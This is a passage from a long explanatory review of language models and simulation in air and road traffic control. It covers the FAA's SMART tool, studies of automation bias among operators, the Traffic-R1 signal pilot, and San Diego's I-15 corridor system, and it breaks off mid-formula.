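*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as the controller for a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. In each conversation, the model answered 36 recorded radio calls from the pilot. The study varied the prompt (five versions, from a one-line role to a long list of rules), whether the model saw a transcript of another flight as an example, and whether the conversation so far contained the model's own earlier replies or the real controller's. Three repeats of each combination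 produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

There was no simulator. The pilot's lines stayed the same whatever the model answered, so a wrong instruction never moved an aircraft, and the pilot never questioned it.

Another model, GPT-5.5, graded a selection of replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for handling callsigns but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness. The selection consisted of the replies most similar to the real controller's, which raised the averages. However, GPT-5.5's grades may be too low. A human expert regraded 180 replies and gave them an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89, although the expert could see GPT-5.5's grades.

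More detailed prompts didn't help. With the longest one, models tended to reply "Roger", and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. In one case, a model replied "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and handed the pilot over to Hayward. Replacing the model's earlier replies with the real controller's largely fixed this, but it also made models more likely to invent wind and air pressure readings, because the controller's replies had included some.

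Ghazanfari and colleagues think the models mostly lacked information, such as live traffic and weather, that no prompt can supply. They recommend keeping current models outside the control loop and using them to draft routine calls or to help with training. A simulated check would catch only some of the errors. It would show the distance shrinking if a model sent one aircraft towards another. But a wrong radio frequency or a forgotten handover doesn't change how the simulated aircraft flies, so to catch these errors a program would have to compare the call with a list of frequencies and required steps.

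### What SMART predicts and who decides

The largest recent deployment of AI in American air traffic control is a federal tool for planning before aircraft take off. Language models have also been tried at this stage. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe ChatATC, a conversational system trained on more than 80,000 records of past programmes for delaying flights on the ground. Its developers deliberately kept their tests away from safety-critical decisions. It is less clear whether the new federal tool contains a language model.

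The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using the tool, called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), around Washington's three main airports on September 21, 2026. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the tool uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, airspace conditions and operational constraints. It then predicts traffic flows, identifies "potential conflicts" and recommends routes and departure times. These conflicts mainly involve too many flights needing the same runway or airspace at the same time, rather than two aircraft about to pass too close to each other.

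The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract with the company Air Space Intelligence in June, describes SMART as part of a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services. That system estimates traffic and capacity across the country from flight plans and live positions, and managers at the FAA's national command centre are to use it to adjust schedules and routes.

Neither document names the type of AI. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) describes it as predictive analytics, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI". Both descriptions suggest forecasting software rather than a language model, but they don't rule out using a language model for a part such as summarising recommendations.

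People make the decisions at every stage. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, sets out the sequence:

1. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing.
2. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
3. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
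4. Local managers decide whether to act on them.

Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, even if a recommended route brings two flights too close together. A bad recommendation should therefore normally cause delay or extra work before it causes danger.

The fixed minima are little help in checking this kind of plan. Suppose a sector can handle 40 aircraft an hour and 46 are due, and SMART proposes moving eight of them to a neighbouring sector that expects 30 and can also handle 40. Both sectors then have 38, and the plan passes. If a storm or a missing controller cuts the neighbour's capacity to 35, the plan has only moved the congestion. That capacity can't be looked up in a rulebook because it depends on the weather forecast and on who is working that day, just as a detour's result depends on conditions on the road it uses.

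The June announcement mentions "real-time predictive modeling" for rerouting flights around severe weather. Neither FAA document explains whether the software simulates a recommendation and compares the result with that of leaving the flights alone.

### Savings without a stated baseline

On November 10, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres, which control traffic between airports. Daleo (2026), in *FAA’s SMART AI System Now Active at All 22 ARTCCs*, and Pope both report the agency's results. SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total.

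Those figures depend on what the flights would have done otherwise, which nobody observed. The FAA may have compared each flight with its original plan, with similar flights on other days or with a simulation, but Pope doesn't give the method. The average also covers only the rerouted flights. If 180 flights each saved 10 minutes but moved into airspace where 900 others lost 2 minutes each, the total saving would be zero. Someone checking a road traffic plan would look for the same effect on the streets around a detour.

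### Objections and replies

*FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reported the day after the launch that the controllers' union, NATCA, had played no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reported that other critics argued the tool wouldn't solve air traffic control's bigger problems. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had made the opposite case in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), arguing that no FAA facility could see the whole national airspace in one picture and that fairly small changes to schedules and routes could prevent bottlenecks.

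On October 9, more than two dozen members of Congress asked for a pause. Their letter, from the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), objected that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. They were also concerned that overworked staff might rely too much on the tool's advice. Among the things they asked for were:

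- the AI models that SMART uses, and evidence of their accuracy in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages;
- the signed safety risk document, if one exists;
- whether staff can override a recommendation that local managers have accepted, and whether anyone records it;
- the measures that would decide whether the 90-day evaluation had succeeded.

The letter also cites a federal memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. That classification requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and training for operators. The members asked whether the department had applied the memorandum to SMART.

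Duffy replied that controllers would always control the airspace and that SMART only gives them more tools. His department added that SMART doesn't actively manage planes in the air. Its first task was to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather. *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (Centre for Aviation, 2026) reports that an FAA adviser had promised in June a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Representative Don Beyer, who signed the letter, had told Graham a week earlier that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026).

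These replies address who is in charge, but not whether the advice is good. Human decision-makers protect against a bad recommendation only if they can recognise it, and a local manager can't easily tell from a proposed route whether the forecast behind it is sound. Test results would help managers judge the forecast, but as Pope notes, the November announcement didn't address the questions about safety testing and training. It also came 50 days after the launch, although the lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide deployment.

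### The November ground stop

On Friday, November 13, three days after SMART's expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country because of a communication fault that affected all the en-route centres. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART the same evening, and officials pointed to ageing equipment. *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (ABC News, 2026) also reports that the administration blamed old, overloaded technology.

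CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) gives a more specific account from sources, who said that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system caused a reboot, a crash and then the outage. The FAA later attributed the stop to a flood of data from two sites, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The two accounts could describe the same chain of events, but neither involves SMART.

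The outage is still relevant to SMART, which combines 200 streams of data and depends on the networks that carry them. If the tool used old positions or yesterday's staffing without warning operators, its forecast could look as reliable as a good one. The lawmakers had asked five weeks earlier how SMART performs with degraded data or during an outage.

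## The operator's decision after a simulation

A road operator can refuse a plan that has been simulated, just as managers can refuse SMART's recommendations. Operators often know things that are missing from the simulation, but experiments with pilots and other users of decision aids suggest that seeing a recommendation can stop people from using what they know.

### What the operator can add

For example, shortly before 5 pm a truck might break down in the left lane of the three-lane motorway from the lane-closure test. The motorway carries 4,500 cars an hour. The plan closes that lane until 5:30 and puts up signs for a detour along Mill Road, starting at an exit 1.5 km behind the truck. The plan passes because the queue doesn't reach the exit in the simulation.

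The operator may have information that won't affect the simulated result unless someone enters it. For example, a camera might show a van unloading on Mill Road and blocking half of it, the tow crew might radio that the job will take an hour, or the operator might remember that a nearby stadium empties at 5:15. The operator can also refuse a plan for reasons unrelated to traffic flow, such as the police needing Mill Road.

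*Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* (Morar and Baber, 2017) measured how much people improve on the accuracy of an automated aid in a road-monitoring task. The aid was right either 81% or 25% of the time. People working with it were right 87 to 96% of the time in every condition, so they improved on both versions. They ignored the poor aid but tended to accept the good aid's suggestions even when these were wrong. Operators may therefore be more likely to miss a simulator's errors when it is usually right.

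### A fact the aid left out

A study of 32 airline pilots closely parallels the case of the van on Mill Road. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), the pilots had to choose another airport after their destination closed. The aid recommended Hanover, one of the airline's preferred airports, but it didn't consider traffic, which was so heavy there that the airport was running out of capacity. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without taking the traffic into account.

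| What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Hints about every airport throughout the flight, no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Hints during normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and the groups were small, with eight in each. In the recommendations group, the two pilots who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options first.

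The hints also introduced a bias by marking slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Pilots considered the wet runways harmless but found the red hard to ignore, and some looked at Hanover because of it.

The aid saved time only in some situations. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those without. When a passenger needed a hospital urgently, recommendations alone did not save time, probably because pilots checked only the nearest airport. Pilots who had also seen hints beforehand decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this could be chance (p = 0.073). A control room could try something similar by showing the state of likely detour roads all day, so that operators already know the conditions on Mill Road when the truck breaks down.

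### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The same people can do both. In the first of two experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid other ships. An aid recommended turning left or right and was wrong in 4 of 32 cases. The students followed 68% of the wrong recommendations and 72% of the correct ones, so they could hardly tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

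A student who always followed the aid would have turned the right way 28 times out of 32. Assuming that students who rejected its advice turned the other way, the average student was right about 21 times. Of the roughly 11 errors, 8 came from rejecting good advice and 3 from accepting bad advice. In a second experiment, 56 students used an aid that was wrong in 8 of 32 cases. They followed 57% of its wrong recommendations and 75% of its correct ones.

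These were students in a 45-minute online task, and trained operators may do better, but experience with an aid doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance grew with repeated use, both in brief use and over a longer period. When people were very unsure about a decision, they had little choice but to accept the recommendation. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants trusted less accurate aids less, but their own performance still suffered, possibly because the aid's wrong answer had anchored their thinking.

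Under-reliance has practical causes too. Experienced air traffic controllers interviewed for *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* worried about losing time and control. They also said the algorithms didn't fully capture how controllers resolve conflicts, for example by spreading the penalties over several flights.

### People who could see a forecast

Few experiments show people a forecast of what their own choice would do. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) reports one that did, run for the FAA with 16 novices. Participants had four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm while also handling alerts and messages. When they clicked on a route, the tool showed its predicted weather, congestion and delay after three seconds. In most scenarios, the tool also recommended either one route or three. In half of those scenarios the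 tool was unreliable, and any single route it recommended in them was not the best one.

The unreliable tool did little damage when participants had few alerts and messages to handle, because they had time to look at other routes. Scores were the lowest in the experiment when participants used the unreliable tool while handling many alerts and messages. Half the participants had learned beforehand when the tool would be unreliable, and this helped them only when they were busy. Operators are busy in the first minutes of an incident, so training them on where the simulator tends to fail could help more than its developers might expect from tests with few alerts and messages.

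Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, tested a display that showed 24 experienced ship navigators the planned routes of other ships and the predicted meeting point. Most navigators trusted the display and used it in their decisions, and they broke the international collision rules more often with it than without. The prediction holds only while each ship follows the route it has shared. Likewise, the Mill Road result holds only if the truck is gone by 5:30.

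### Five planners and a simulated evacuation

A simulation may be more useful for finding faults in a plan than for approving it. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) gave five emergency planners at a university a simulation of 12,278 people leaving a graduation ceremony. A language model chooses each simulated person's destination and gives a reason, and an ordinary program moves the crowd. Users can place police officers, block exits or reword an announcement, watch the effect, and go back to an earlier moment to try something else. They can also click on a simulated person to read the reason.

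After a guided tornado exercise, each planner spent 45 minutes on a simulated attack by a gunman, and three of them then worked on it together. One planner saw people who needed ramps crossing the whole stadium because only one accessible exit was available. The team had not raised this in earlier discussion exercises, and according to the study, the observation led to real changes to the infrastructure. Another planner watched people ignore his announcement and carry on towards an exit near a fire. He was frustrated at first, then recognised that his own expectation had been a planning bias.

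The planners found faults in the simulation as well. During the simulated attack, people gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner questioned them through the interface and learned they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. Another noticed that their answers were too similar for a crowd of 12,000.

The study didn't measure whether the planners' decisions improved, and it had no comparison group. All five planners came from one team, and three had helped to shape the system. In the individual sessions they made 259 changes but looked up simulated people's reasons only 35 times. One said she sometimes forgot that she could. The sessions were also far longer than an operator can spend during an incident, so the method suits plans that a control room prepares in advance. While preparing such plans, staff could ask why simulated drivers stay on the motorway.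 They might discover, for instance, that drivers who have already passed the previous junction never see the model's sign.

### Ways of showing a result

The experiments cover some of the ways a control room could present a simulated plan. In the table, "None" means that no study described here tested that way of presenting a plan.

| What the operator sees | Closest test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
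| One recommendation | Woroch and colleagues, against three | Higher scores when the tool was reliable, no clear difference when it wasn't |
| A ranked list | Zhang and colleagues | 6 of 8 pilots overlooked the traffic |
| A confidence figure | Pharmer and colleagues | No measurable benefit |
| A range across simulation runs | None | |
| The factors behind the advice | Pharmer and colleagues, explained before the task | Wrong advice followed 68% of the time, against 85% in an earlier experiment |
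| Actions not simulated | None | |

The confidence figures may have failed because they were poorly matched to the errors. They ranged from 65 to 80%, while the aid's error rate rose from zero on easy problems to 41% on hard ones. *Engaging with AI* (2025) did find that people relied on an aid more sensibly when they saw its confidence, and that questions prompting them to reflect made them more critical. However, they still tended to follow the aid when it was wrong.

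The result for explaining the factors is promising but weak, because it compares two separate experiments and the aid's algorithm changed between them. Preferences are also a poor guide to performance, since a format that people like can still hide a missing fact. The experienced controllers preferred a single plain solution to a heat map, and in the route-planning study a short written explanation was more popular than a flowchart or annotated tables.

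### A display for the lane closure

For the broken-down truck, simple arithmetic can supply the figures. With the capacity and speeds from the lane-closure test (3,800 cars an hour, 20 km/h in the queue and 100 km/h elsewhere), the end of the queue moves backwards at

$$w=\frac{q-3800}{190-q/100}\ \text{km/h}$$

where $q$ is the number of cars an hour that arrive from behind. Without a detour, $q$ is 4,500 and the queue is 2.4 km long after half an hour. If 10% of drivers take the detour, $q$ is 4,050 and the queue is 0.8 km long. The operator might then see the following (the range across runs and the delays on Mill Road are invented).

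| Line | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Plan, version 2 | Close left lane 5:00–5:30 pm. Sign detour by Mill Road. |
| Result | Queue 0.8 km (0.6–1.1 km in 20 runs). Without detour 2.4 km. Exit is at 1.5 km. |
| Elsewhere | Detour adds 6 minutes per diverted car and 25 seconds per local car. |
| Assumed, not measured | 10% of drivers take the detour. Truck gone by 5:30. |
| Fails if | Fewer than 6% take the detour, or the lane stays closed for more than 54 minutes. |
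| Not simulated | Tow truck's arrival, crew safety, crashes, ambulances, height limits |
| Look first | Mill Road camera, tow crew's latest estimate |
| Traffic data | From 4:52 pm. Result expires at 5:05. |
| Decision | Carry out, edit or refuse |

The display has no green tick because a tick would give the operator no information about the van. The operator can check the "Fails if" line by counting cars, since 6% of drivers is about 43 extra cars on the exit ramp in ten minutes. If fewer turn up, the plan's pass in the simulator no longer holds.

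The control room could also hide the result until the operator has checked the camera and formed a view. According to Zhang and colleagues, asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance, but people dislike it and get no help while they make that first decision. Nobody has tested this display, and nine lines may be too many for a busy operator. A trial could include plans with known faults and count the bad plans that operators accept and the good ones they refuse.

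### When the plan changes after the check

A pass applies to the plan that the simulator ran, which may differ from what happens on the road. German rail dispatchers work with a similar gap. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a live pilot in which the assistant's recommendations appear outside the main control system. DB InfraGO plans to build them into that system, which should make it easier for dispatchers and signal setters to communicate. In a road control room, an operator copying a plan from one screen to another could easily type 6:30 instead of 5:30.

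Delay matters even if every detail of the plan is correct. If the detour signs come on ten minutes late, the queue first grows at the faster rate and reaches 1.4 km by 5:30 instead of 0.8 km. The plan still passes, but with only 100 metres to spare, and the share of drivers it needs rises from 6% to about 9%.

A plan can lose all its benefit if only part of it is carried out. If the sign is broken and the crew closes the lane anyway, traffic will behave as in the baseline run, with a queue of 2.4 km. If the plan also lengthens the green on Mill Road but nobody changes the signal, none of the runs simulated that situation.

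Some edits don't need a new run:

- Notifying the ambulance service changes nothing in the simulation.
- Keeping the lane closed until 5:45 stays within the 54 minutes for which the plan passes, provided that staff have already simulated longer closures.
- A stronger message on the sign changes the share of drivers who leave, so the operator can compare the new estimate with the 6% limit and with the highest share that Mill Road can take.
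- Moving the detour to another road, closing a second lane or changing a signal does need a new run, as does a second crash.

A program can remove the label "checked" as soon as anyone edits the plan, and restore it only if the new version matches a case that passed. When a rerun takes five minutes and the queue is growing, the operator may reasonably act without waiting for it. The log should then show that the operator acted on an unchecked plan.

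### Checks that belong to someone else

A detour plan involves more than traffic flow. Li and colleagues' survey of language models in traffic operations lists an independent check for each kind of task. Four of these checks are relevant to the Mill Road plan, in addition to those on incident response.

| Task | Check before use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the network | Right place and time, consistent numbers, fresh data, permission to query | Are the 4:52 counts from this carriageway? |
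| Changing signals | Feasible phase, minimum times, no conflicting greens, deadline, approved fallback | Does the longer green leave pedestrians enough time? |
| Informing travellers | Connected route, valid alert, accessibility, authority to publish | Is Mill Road open, and may this operator post the message? |
| Running the simulation | Valid syntax, physical plausibility, calibration, reproducibility, stated assumptions | Does the display state the 10%? |

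An ordinary program can do most of these checks, and it should do them before the operator sees the plan. An operator who has to verify minimum green times by hand will have less attention left for the camera.

The survey also lists automation bias, the tendency to leave an aid's errors unchallenged, as a failure that needs its own safeguards. It proposes sign-off, training, and clear roles for auditing and reversing decisions. Sign-off is the easiest to introduce, and the supervised trial of Traffic-R1, a signal-control model, relied on experts to approve routine plans. But the pilots who chose Hanover had full authority to reject it, so sign-off is a weak safeguard unless someone also measures how often operators catch errors.

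### Who answers for the decision

In the United States, the public body or official in charge of the road stays responsible for temporary traffic control even if a language model drafts the plan. The software supplier's share of liability depends on contracts and local law. Li and colleagues want records that link the versions of the model and tools to the recommendation and the approval, so that investigators can examine each party's role. For the Mill Road plan, the record should also include what the display showed, any edits and what the crew did.

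The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. Suppliers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The road authority that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027.

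Whether a plan checker falls under these rules depends on its function. A conventional simulator that only follows rules written by people is probably not an AI system under the Act, but a language model that drafts plans is. That model might still not count as a safety component if it only suggests detours to save time. It is more likely to count if its failure could endanger people, for example because the control room relies on it to keep traffic away from a crew. An authority can avoid arguing over whether the rules apply by meeting the oversight duties anyway, since most of them make sense for any plan checker.

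In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with Australian and other partners, published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as traffic signals. The guidance calls for human oversight and ways to fail safely, and it advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such systems. On that advice, a language model may propose a longer green on Mill Road, but the signal controller's fixed rules should prevent conflicting greens regardless of what the model proposes or the operator approves.

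## Evidence from real roads

Only deployment on real roads can show whether simulating a plan first leads to better decisions, and very little work on language models has reached that stage. Li and colleagues surveyed 127 reports on language models in road traffic and city transit and sorted them by the most realistic test each model had undergone.

| Stage | Kind of test | Reports |
|---|---|---|
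| M0 | Design only | 3 |
| M1 | Working example without a numerical comparison | 26 |
| M2 | Offline or simulated test against a numerical reference | 97 |
| M3 | Limited live pilot | 1 |
| M4 | Documented, sustained routine use | 0 |

The scale describes a test's setting, not its quality. M2, for example, includes both a set of 50 database questions and a simulated network of traffic signals.

The search covered January 2023 to August 2026 and used English terms in one index, OpenAlex. The team added references it already had and some targeted checks, and AI tools helped with the screening. Two reports can describe the same experiment, and a control room that uses a language model without publishing anything would not appear. The zero at M4 therefore means that the team found no documented case. Even if the search missed ten live pilots, simulated and offline tests would still outnumber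 them by almost nine to one.

### Ten junctions in a Chinese city

The one live pilot tested Traffic-R1, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that chooses which traffic movements get a green light. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. Traffic-R1 first learned from 3,000 traffic situations. For each one, a model had suggested an action, SUMO had tested it, and two traffic-control experts had accepted or corrected it. Traffic-R1 then practised on a grid of 16 junctions in CityFlow, another traffic simulator.

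The pilot covered ten connected junctions in the business district of a large city that the paper doesn't name. They serve over 55,000 vehicles a day. Regulations ruled out direct control by the model, so the team used this procedure:

1. A forecasting program, trained on the previous 30 days of traffic, predicts the next day's flows.
2. Traffic-R1 writes a signal plan for those flows.
3. Experts at the traffic authority review the plan and approve it.
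4. If an incident occurs during the day, the model can adjust the signals under expert supervision.

For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control. The team measured queues on weekdays from 4:00 to 7:30 pm, excluding public holidays.

| Measure | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
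| Staff hours per day | Over 2 | Over 0.5 | About −75% |

The cause of the shorter queues is unclear because the paper by Li and colleagues doesn't show that traffic was equally heavy in both sets of weeks. The paper also gives no estimate of uncertainty and doesn't state the unit of queue length, which could be cars or metres. No independent group has confirmed the result.

The missing comparison of traffic levels matters most because small changes in demand have a large effect on queues, as in the motorway example. At a signal that can pass 1,000 cars an hour, a drop in arrivals from 1,100 to 1,090 an hour would shorten the queue by 10%, slightly more than the whole reported gain.

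Three weeks of each method is also a small sample. There are 20 ways to split six weeks into two groups of three, so even if every Traffic-R1 week had beaten every manual week, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

The saving in staff time is easier to believe, since reviewing a plan takes less work than writing one. But Zou and colleagues don't report how often the experts changed or refused a plan, so the experts' review may partly explain the shorter queues. The paper also gives no separate results for incidents during the pilot. In an offline test on 200 incident descriptions, 85% of Traffic-R1's choices matched the action that traffic managers had taken, compared with 93% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

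### No forecast for the same junctions

The paper's simulated results come from five traffic datasets for Jinan and Hangzhou. Average travel time with Traffic-R1 was 21 to 44% lower than with fixed signal timings, but only 1 to 7% lower than with a max-pressure controller. Advanced-CoLight, one of the older controllers that the team trained on each test network, had shorter travel times than Traffic-R1 on three of the five datasets, although the paper states that Traffic-R1 outperformed all of these older controllers.

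These figures are not forecasts for the pilot, because they come from other road networks, measure travel time instead of queues, and compare the model with fixed timings or other software instead of human operators. For the same reasons, the 9.3% figure is not evidence for or against the simulation results.

The pilot also doesn't test simulation as a safeguard, since its daily procedure includes a traffic forecast and an expert review but no simulation of the plan. Adding one would have been fairly easy, because the model wrote routine plans a day ahead. The team could have simulated each plan many times overnight, stored the predicted queue and compared it with the real one the next evening.

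Two tests on Interstate 24 in Tennessee also used controllers trained in simulation, one with variable speed limits and the other with 100 vehicles. Such tests can show whether a controller learned something useful in a simulator, but a control room checking a plan needs a prediction of how that plan will affect the traffic on the road now.

### How San Diego chose its plans

San Diego's Interstate 15 system made such predictions without a language model. It covered 21 miles of freeway and the roads around it, and began regular operation in March 2014. Dion and Skabardonis report that every 15 minutes, the software compared current traffic with normal traffic for that time and day. If it found a problem and an operator confirmed it, the software combined ramp-meter rates, signal timings, sign messages and bus changes into several response plans. It then simulated the next 60 minutes under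 each plan and with no plan.

Each plan's score was the percentage reduction in person-delay, which includes the delay of every person in a vehicle, so a full bus counts more than a car. In one example, the software compared five plans for an incident expected to block four northbound lanes for three hours. The best plan reduced person-delay by only 0.29%, while two others increased it by 3.87% and 5.20%.

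The best plan went to every agency whose equipment it would use, and one refusal could stop it. At first, the system counted an unanswered request as a refusal. From March 2014 it counted an unanswered request as approval, so a plan could go ahead without anyone having looked at it.

The team also changed how it calculated the score. The first version covered the whole corridor, so a plan that helped in one area scored close to zero, and operators often ignored it. The later version counted only roads near the incident and other roads where conditions changed noticeably, which can make the same plan score much higher. For example, a saving of 50 person-hours is 1% of a corridor total of 5,000 but 5% of the 1,000 person-hours lost near the incident. Operators need to know which roads the percentage covers to interpret a threshold for accepting plans.

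### Two thousand evaluations and very few plans

Dion and Skabardonis list the system's activity in ten sample periods between August 2014 and June 2015, totaling 107 days. In that time, the software prepared plans for 335 events and ran 2,115 simulated evaluations (about 20 a day), including those with no plan.

Most scores lay between −5 and +5. When regular operation began, a plan needed a score of at least 25 to go ahead. The team lowered this threshold to 18 and then 8 in May 2014, to 7 in March 2015 and to 6 in May 2015. Even so, the agencies carried out very few plans (the report doesn't give the number). Some team members opposed a lower threshold because frequent changes could disrupt traffic.

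During an incident in Escondido on March 25, 2015, for example, the software prepared ten plans in about two hours. Two of them received scores, 3.9 and 1.4, both below the threshold of 7, so no plan was put into effect.

If the scores were accurate, the check usefully stopped agencies from changing signals and signs for little or no benefit. There are reasons to think many plans did offer little. For instance, San Diego let all drivers use the express lanes for free during major incidents, so a detour could help less.

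But the scores had known faults. The team corrected a bug in the calculation in April 2014. In November, it found that the state's data system often marked very low traffic counts as faulty, even though low counts are correct downstream of a crash, where few cars get past. The software had been replacing these counts with historical ones, which made the scores swing suddenly. Some plans may therefore have passed or failed because of bad data. Refused plans were not used, so there were no results to show whether refusing them was a mistake.

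### How accurate the forecasts were

The San Diego system stored its forecasts and later compared them with live data, and a dashboard showed simulated and observed travel times together. Dion and Skabardonis describe these tools but don't summarise the errors. USDOT prepared a separate test plan for the decision support system, and the evaluations of San Diego and Dallas ended in 2017, according to FHWA. The Kansas City project published errors of up to 20 mph, but these were for forecasts of traffic rather than of a plan's effects.

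One older San Diego forecast did get a clear test, and its demand was 20% too low. In 2008, consultants used data from 2003 to model the corridor as they expected it to be in 2012. They later compared the model with traffic from 2010 and 2011 and had to correct it before using it again.

The corrected model predicted that changing signal timings within 15 minutes of a major incident would reduce delay by 5%, and that responding after 45 minutes would bring only half the benefit. It also predicted a 7% reduction from a new method of ramp metering, which controls how fast cars enter the freeway. These runs assumed that 30% of travellers would have nearly perfect information, but in a survey before the launch, more than half of regular drivers said they would stay on the freeway even in heavy congestion. As of June 2015, the new ramp metering was not in operation, so nobody could compare its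 predicted benefit with a real one.

### An evaluation that relied on simulation

The official evaluation of the San Diego and Dallas projects didn't measure their effect on traffic directly, according to FHWA's overview, *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program*. The systems had activated too few times for that, and the evaluators lacked comparable incidents from before and after the launch. Other projects, including road widening, were changing traffic in both regions. The evaluators therefore relied mainly on simulations made after deployment. Dallas's US-75 project used different modelling tools from San Diego's, so the two sites are hard to compare.

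USDOT reports that this modelling found better travel times in San Diego and benefits that easily outweighed the costs. The evaluators used the same Aimsun model as the live system, with some adjustments and partial recalibration. The evaluation therefore shares any error in the model used to choose the plans. If that model overestimates how many drivers will take a detour, the results will look favourable even if real drivers stayed on the freeway.

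Surveys and reports from operators provide more direct evidence. Surveys before and after the launch found that few drivers had switched to public transport. Operators in both regions said they understood conditions on their corridors better, and San Diego's network managers found the system helpful after major crashes and during sporting events. These benefits to operators are real, but they could come from shared data and closer cooperation between agencies as much as from the simulations.

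World Highways' *California traffic management system using simulation has successful trial* quotes the regional association of governments on an early San Diego test in which automatically triggered simulations alone determined the response to a freeway incident. The test showed that the software could choose a plan without human help, but this does not establish that the chosen plan reduces delay.

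Caltrans drew on San Diego's experience for its Connected Corridors programme, which includes the later Interstate 210 project. Tennessee began a similar system on Interstate 24, but without live microscopic simulation. USDOT mentions both successors but gives no results for either.

### Simulated and measured effects side by side

The table puts these cases next to two simulation studies from earlier sections.

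| Case | Language model? | Simulated effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-R1, signals | Yes | Travel time 21 to 44% lower than with fixed timings, on other networks | Mean queue 9.3% shorter than under manual control |
| SimTIO, mixed plans | Yes | Time loss at bottlenecks 9.2% lower | None |
| San Diego, signals changed within 15 minutes | No | Delay 5% lower | None |
| San Diego, new ramp metering | No | Delay 7% lower | None (not in operation by June 2015) |
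| San Diego, plans scored during incidents | No | Mostly between 5% less and 5% more person-delay | None |
| Athens, template plans | No | Delay 17 to 71% lower | None |

Only Traffic-R1 has an entry in both columns, but its two figures come from different roads and use different measures. The savings the FAA reported from SMART would not provide a comparison either, because the agency did not state a baseline.

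The simulated effects also differ widely, and the largest come from studies that weren't used to justify changes on a real road. In San Diego's live system, which started each simulation from current traffic and compared every plan with doing nothing, the effects were usually 5% or less. The gap is partly due to differences in the kinds of incident and in how each team measured delay. Even so, a control room probably won't see every plan cut delay by a third.

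### A trial of the check itself

To learn whether the check helps, a control room has to vary the check and keep the source of the plans the same. A language model could draft a plan for every incident, and the simulator could run them all. In a randomly chosen half of incidents, the operator would see the simulation result before deciding. In the other half, the computer would store the result without showing it to the operator, who would decide as soon as the draft was ready, so that the comparison includes the delay the check causes. A supervisor could still step in if a hidden result showed serious danger.

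Assigning each incident to a group at random is better than the Traffic-R1 pilot's method of alternating by week. With random assignment, bad weather or a school holiday would affect both groups. The main measure would be the real delay after each incident, whether or not the operator used the plan.

Such a trial would need many incidents. If the standard deviation of delay is as large as its mean, which is plausible when a few crashes cause most of the delay, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement requires

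$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{100}{10}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}570$$

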